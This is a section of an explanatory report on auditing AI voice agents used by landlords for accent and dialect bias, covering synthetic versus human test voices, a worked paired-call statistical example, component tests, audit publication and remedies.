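### Human and synthetic voices

Synthetic voices are cheap and give a more controlled comparison than human testers, who often know what the test is for. But a synthetic accent may not sound much like the real one.

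Suppliers' stock voices vary a lot in how well they match their accent labels. In *It's not a representation of me*, listeners who had the intended accents themselves recognised Speechify's African voices as African 78% of the time and its Indian voices as Indian 67% of the time. They recognised ElevenLabs' African and Indian voices far less often, and none of them recognised its Australian voices as Australian. Those voices date from 2024, but an auditor still can't assume that an accent label is accurate.

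Cloning a real speaker works better. In *CodecMOS-Accent*, Huang, Sanders and Cooper (2026) had 25 listeners rate on a five-point scale how well speech from 15 cloning systems kept the original speaker's accent. Real recordings scored 4.68, the best system 4.48 and the worst 3.36. The most natural-sounding system scored 4.10, so an auditor who picks the voice that sounds most natural may lose part of the accent. All the accents came from countries such as Scotland, South Africa and the US, and results may be worse for accents that the systems' makers had less data on.

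Naturalness ratings are also a poor check because an accurate accent can lower a voice's score. In *How Should We Evaluate Naturalness for Synthetic Speech with a Foreign Accent?* (2026), listeners consistently rated Japanese-accented synthetic speech as less natural than native-accented speech, regardless of their instructions or whether their first language was English or Japanese.

A better check is to ask people from the speaker's own region to rate the accent itself. *Beyond Utterance-Level Speaker Similarity* (2026) describes a test with 15 such listeners for each Scottish or Australian voice. The researchers dropped listeners who nearly always gave accent and voice the same rating, since they probably weren't telling the two apart. Local listeners can be generous. In a study by Huang and colleagues, listeners who shared the speaker's accent gave higher accent scores than those who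 didn't (4.24 against 3.96). Mixing in unlabeled real recordings of the same speaker would show how generous they are.

The evidence on whether synthetic voices change a test's result is mixed. In a University of Washington study, audio models' scores differed more between accents with human speakers than with synthetic ones. But *Bias in the Ear of the Listener* found the same trends with stock synthetic voices as with voices cloned from three real speakers, who had American, British and Indian accents. That comparison is limited by the small number of speakers and because cloned voices are also synthetic. Ray and colleagues, who also used synthetic accents, call their accent results "indicative rather than definitive".

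Synthetic callers also behave differently from people. Ray and colleagues note that theirs were more patient than real users and had perfect memories. A simulated caller that repeats its surname four times without complaint will finish calls that a tired renter would abandon. Bogavelli and colleagues had to rerun 12% of a sample of calls, nearly always because the simulated caller had not followed its instructions.

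If synthetic callers have milder accents and more patience than real ones, a gap that appears with them is probably real, but finding no gap is weak evidence that the agent is fair. Auditors can use synthetic voices to search for gaps over thousands of calls, then use human speakers to confirm them. Even if the synthetic calls show no gap, auditors should test with human speakers before declaring an agent fair.

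### A worked example

Suppose an auditor runs 400 pairs of calls and records whether each caller got an appointment:

| | Dialect speaker got one | Dialect speaker didn't |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream speaker got one | 300 | 42 |
| Mainstream speaker didn't | 18 | 40 |

The mainstream speakers succeeded in 342 of 400 calls (85.5%) and the dialect speakers in 318 (79.5%). The net measure is 10.5% − 4.5% = 6 points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2 to 10 points. For every 100 dialect speakers who call, about six more leave without an appointment than if the agent treated them like mainstream speakers.

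McNemar's test shows whether luck could explain the gap. It ignores the 340 pairs in which both callers fared alike, because they contain no information about who did better. If dialect made no difference, the other 60 would split roughly 30 to 30. The test statistic is:

(42 − 18)² ÷ (42 + 18) = 576 ÷ 60 = 9.6

A split at least this uneven would happen by chance about once in 500 tries (p ≈ 0.002). Some software applies a correction for small samples, which gives a test statistic of 8.8 and a p-value of 0.003, but the conclusion is the same. Pairing the calls does help, since an auditor who treated the 800 calls as two unrelated groups would get a p-value of about 0.03 from the same data.

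The p-value doesn't measure the size of the gap. With 40,000 pairs and the same share of split results, a net gap of only 0.6 points would also give a test statistic of 9.6.

The four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb from US employment law, flags a group whose selection rate is below 80% of the most favoured group's. Here the ratio of success rates is 79.5 ÷ 85.5 = 0.93, so the agent passes. It would fail only if the dialect speakers' rate fell below 68.4%, a gap of 17 points. The rule is lenient here because most callers succeed. An auditor who compares failure rates instead will find that dialect speakers are 41% more likely to leave without an appointment (20.5% against 14.5%).

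The rule is too strict for rare outcomes. If the agent transfers 20 of 400 mainstream speakers and 15 of 400 dialect speakers to a person, the ratio is 0.75 and the agent fails, although a difference of five calls could easily be due to chance. The 1978 federal hiring guidelines that contain the rule allowed for both problems. A smaller gap could count if it was statistically and practically significant, and a larger one might not if it was based on small numbers. A landlord therefore learns very little if a vendor reports only that its agent "passes the four-fifths rule."

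The 400 pairs in this example probably aren't independent, because the same speakers make many of the calls. Suppose 20 matched pairs of speakers each made 20 pairs of calls, and results from the same pair of speakers have a correlation of 0.05. The usual adjustment divides the test statistic by 1 + (20 − 1) × 0.05 = 1.95, which reduces it to 4.9 and gives a p-value of about 0.03. At a correlation of 0.1, the p-value is about 0.07 and the finding is no longer significant. Adding speakers therefore helps more than adding calls by the same speakers.

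The repeated calls help to interpret the 18 pairs in which the dialect speaker got the better outcome. Suppose that when the same voice called twice, the outcome changed in 16 of 200 repeats, or 8%. Each speaker would then get the better outcome by chance in about 4% of pairs. After subtracting that, the agent systematically favours the mainstream speaker in about 6.5% of pairs and the dialect speaker in about 0.5%, so nearly all of the 18 were probably due to chance.

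An auditor can use the same figures to plan the size of a test. If about 15% of pairs split, the auditor needs roughly 325 pairs for an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 6 points, and about 1,300 for a gap of 3 points. Both numbers rise if there are few speakers.

### Finding the cause

A gap in the full calls doesn't show which part of the agent produced it. Tests of the separate components can:

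| Test | What goes in | What a gap suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Transcription | Recordings of the test calls, checked against human transcripts | The recogniser mishears the dialect |
| Text | Accurate transcripts of what both callers said | The language model reacts to grammar or vocabulary |
| Audio | The same words in different voices | The audio model reacts to the accent |

In a cascaded agent, the quickest way to check the cause of a gap is to replace the machine transcripts with human ones and rerun the rest of the system. If the gap disappears, the recogniser caused it. The transcription test should count errors in names, numbers and dates separately, since those decide the outcome. Across the seven cascaded systems that Bogavelli and colleagues tested, accuracy on such details correlated at 0.93 with the share of tasks completed.

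Good component results don't guarantee a fair call, partly because an early error can block everything after it. Ray and colleagues found that the most common bottleneck was confirming the customer's identity. Agents misheard names and email addresses even when customers spelled them out, and then couldn't do anything else. A good agent may recover from such a mistake by reading the name back. Component tests also leave out timing. In experiments by Bogavelli and colleagues, accents and background noise hurt the timing of agents' replies more than any other measure.

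Combining components can also produce unexpected bias. *AgentFairBench* cites a simulation in which several AI agents scored credit together and produced bias that the researchers couldn't attribute to any one agent.

A full-call test of a model in one agent doesn't establish how it will behave in another. Ray and colleagues found that accents cut the share of retail tasks completed by 1 percentage point for Google's model, 11 for OpenAI's and 18 for xAI's. Bogavelli and colleagues tested the same OpenAI model, GPT-Realtime-1.5, and found no significant loss of accuracy. They used only a French accent, while Ray and colleagues used several accents, each paired with a different personality, so manner of speaking may explain part of the drop. Chance may also explain part of it, because there were only 114 retail tasks. A landlord choosing between vendors shouldn't rely on either result and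 should ask for a test of the leasing agent itself.

### Who should test, and what they should publish

The vendor can test components and catch problems before release, but it doesn't know how each landlord will set up the agent. The landlord can test the real set-up, including its listings, its screening rules and the staff who take transferred calls. Neither gains much from finding a gap, except where the law rewards testing, as California's employment rules do.

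Outside auditors have less reason to ignore problems than a company testing its own agent. Harvey and colleagues argue that independent audits matter for accountability partly because they are more likely to lead to public reports, and they designed their method so that anyone who can send messages to a chatbot can use it. When they used it to test Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant, they found lower-quality answers to questions in minority dialects, especially when the questions contained typos. They also warn that an audit doesn't produce consequences by itself. A landlord can ignore one unless a regulator, a court or a customer takes it up.

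Making 400 pairs of four-minute calls takes about 53 hours, which a fair-housing group could manage if it keeps its federal grants. *AgentFairBench* cites a method of choosing queries that needed up to 40 times fewer than ordinary stratified sampling, but that result is for automated queries to a model, not phone calls by people.

A published audit should include the four counts for every outcome, not only the two success rates. Purnell and colleagues reported only rates, so nobody can run McNemar's test on Baugh's calls. The audit should also give the date, the software versions, the number of speakers in each group, the scripts and the calls left out. Whoever runs the audit should keep some recordings private, because a developer could train on published ones and improve its score without improving the agent.

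Vendors should also publish results for each group of speakers. In *A Nepali-Accented English Evaluation Dataset for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2026), two large recognisers that get 2% to 3% of words wrong on a standard test got about 38% wrong on Nepali-accented English. A landlord who saw only the standard figure would not expect so many errors. The researchers also advise publishing the reference transcripts and scoring scripts, since scores depend on details such as whether "$50" matches "fifty dollars". Their sample may not represent all Nepali speakers of English, because 43 of the 57 speakers came from one category, Brahmin/Chhetri.

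Auditors need recordings of the calls, because a transcript can hide the error that made someone lose a flat. A reasonable rule would be to keep recordings for the two years a renter normally has to sue, give callers a copy on request, and let an outside auditor hear a sample. A large store of recordings also creates a risk, because thieves could clone the voices. Storing recordings separately from names and deleting them on schedule reduces that risk but doesn't remove it.

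In states where everyone on a call must consent to recording, a tester can ask permission at the start, in the same words on every call, or take written notes instead, as HUD's testers did. Speakers who lend their voices should know whether the auditor will clone their voices, who will keep the clones, and when the auditor will delete them.

An audit's results apply only to the version tested. New recognisers have sometimes made more errors on minority accents than the ones they replaced, and swapping one component can change how well the whole agent handles accents and noise. Among the cascaded systems that Bogavelli and colleagues tested, accents and noise significantly worsened 11% of the results for the most robust system and 87% for the least. The vendor should rerun a fixed set of paired calls before it changes the recogniser, the language model, the instructions or the timing settings,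 and the landlord should repeat the human test at least once a year. The contract should require the vendor to announce such changes, because otherwise the landlord may not know that a new test is needed.

### Remedies

A landlord who finds a gap should first stop the agent from turning anyone away and have staff call back recent callers who left without an appointment. The longer-term fix depends on the cause.

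Better training data helps when the recogniser mishears people. But retraining on African American English has narrowed the accuracy gap without closing it, and one retrained recogniser did much worse on new recordings from the same town. A developer should also hire transcribers who know the dialect. But developers may lack the motive to do this work. Prinos and colleagues relay a 2015 remark by an Apple product manager that the company wasn't working on recognition for African American speakers because "Apple products are for the premium market". Most landlords can't retrain a recogniser, so they can only switch vendors.

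If the model that makes the decisions receives only a transcript, it can't react to the caller's accent, and the loss in quality is smaller than it might seem. *AHELM* ranked a simple cascade, in which OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini Transcribe feeds GPT-4o, sixth of 17 systems, ahead of nine of the 14 audio models. In *Bias in the Ear of the Listener*, models also answered more consistently when they worked from a transcript. But a cascade still passes on the caller's grammar and any transcription errors. In the study by Bogavelli and colleagues, a French accent lowered the cascades' task completion by 10 percentage points on average and 17 in the worst case, while none of the three speech-to-speech models had a significant loss. With background noise added, the cascades lost 19 points and the speech-to-speech models lost fewer than 5 on average.

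The choice therefore depends on the job. For scoring interviews, where an accent can lower the score for the same answer, withholding the audio seems right. For booking viewings, mishearing is the larger danger, and an audio model may serve callers better. A landlord could also combine the two by having an audio model talk to the caller, fill in a short form and read it back, while a separate program applies the income rule to the form alone. The program would receive no information about accent or grammar, although the audio model would still choose which flats to mention.

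Accent conversion would change the caller's speech before the agent processes it, but there is little evidence that this would protect callers. Bokkahalli Satish and colleagues used voice conversion to let people compare how models answer different voices, not to protect callers. Changing a recording's pitch can alter how models treat the speaker, but an accent is harder to adjust. Conversion can garble words, and it doesn't change the caller's grammar. If the software converts only some callers' speech, it first has to sort people by accent, which the landlord is trying to avoid. Some people would also object on principle. Prinos and colleagues quote the scholar Halcyon Lawrence, a speaker of Caribbean English who had to imitate a white American accent to get a navigation system to understand. Lawrence wrote that "to impose an accent upon another is violent". Renters who already put on a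 "white voice" for machines might be glad to have software do it for them, or might resent software doing it without asking.

Transferring callers to a person on request is the simplest remedy and the quickest to add. People can understand callers better than software does. In *Investigating Accent Bias in AI Intelligibility of L2 English Accents* (2026), the accuracy of Siri and Google Assistant varied with the speaker's first language, but the accuracy of five human transcribers didn't. Those five were experts, though, and leasing staff may not do as well. The callers the agent misunderstands will also need the transfer most often, and those who call at night may have to wait until morning.

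People discriminate too, as the telephone experiments show. Researchers at the Australian National University played 30 voices to 153 listeners, who rated women with non-Anglo accents as the least employable, according to ANU's *Unfair accent bias making hiring harsh on women*. People also don't reliably correct a biased AI. In a University of Washington experiment, 528 participants chose between job candidates of different races. They showed little bias when choosing alone, but their choices mirrored a simulated AI's recommendations when those were biased. Staff who take over a call should therefore get the caller's request and the recording, but not the agent's opinion of the caller. The auditor should also include the transfer line in the paired calls, because a landlord doesn't fix discrimination by moving callers from a biased agent to a biased clerk.
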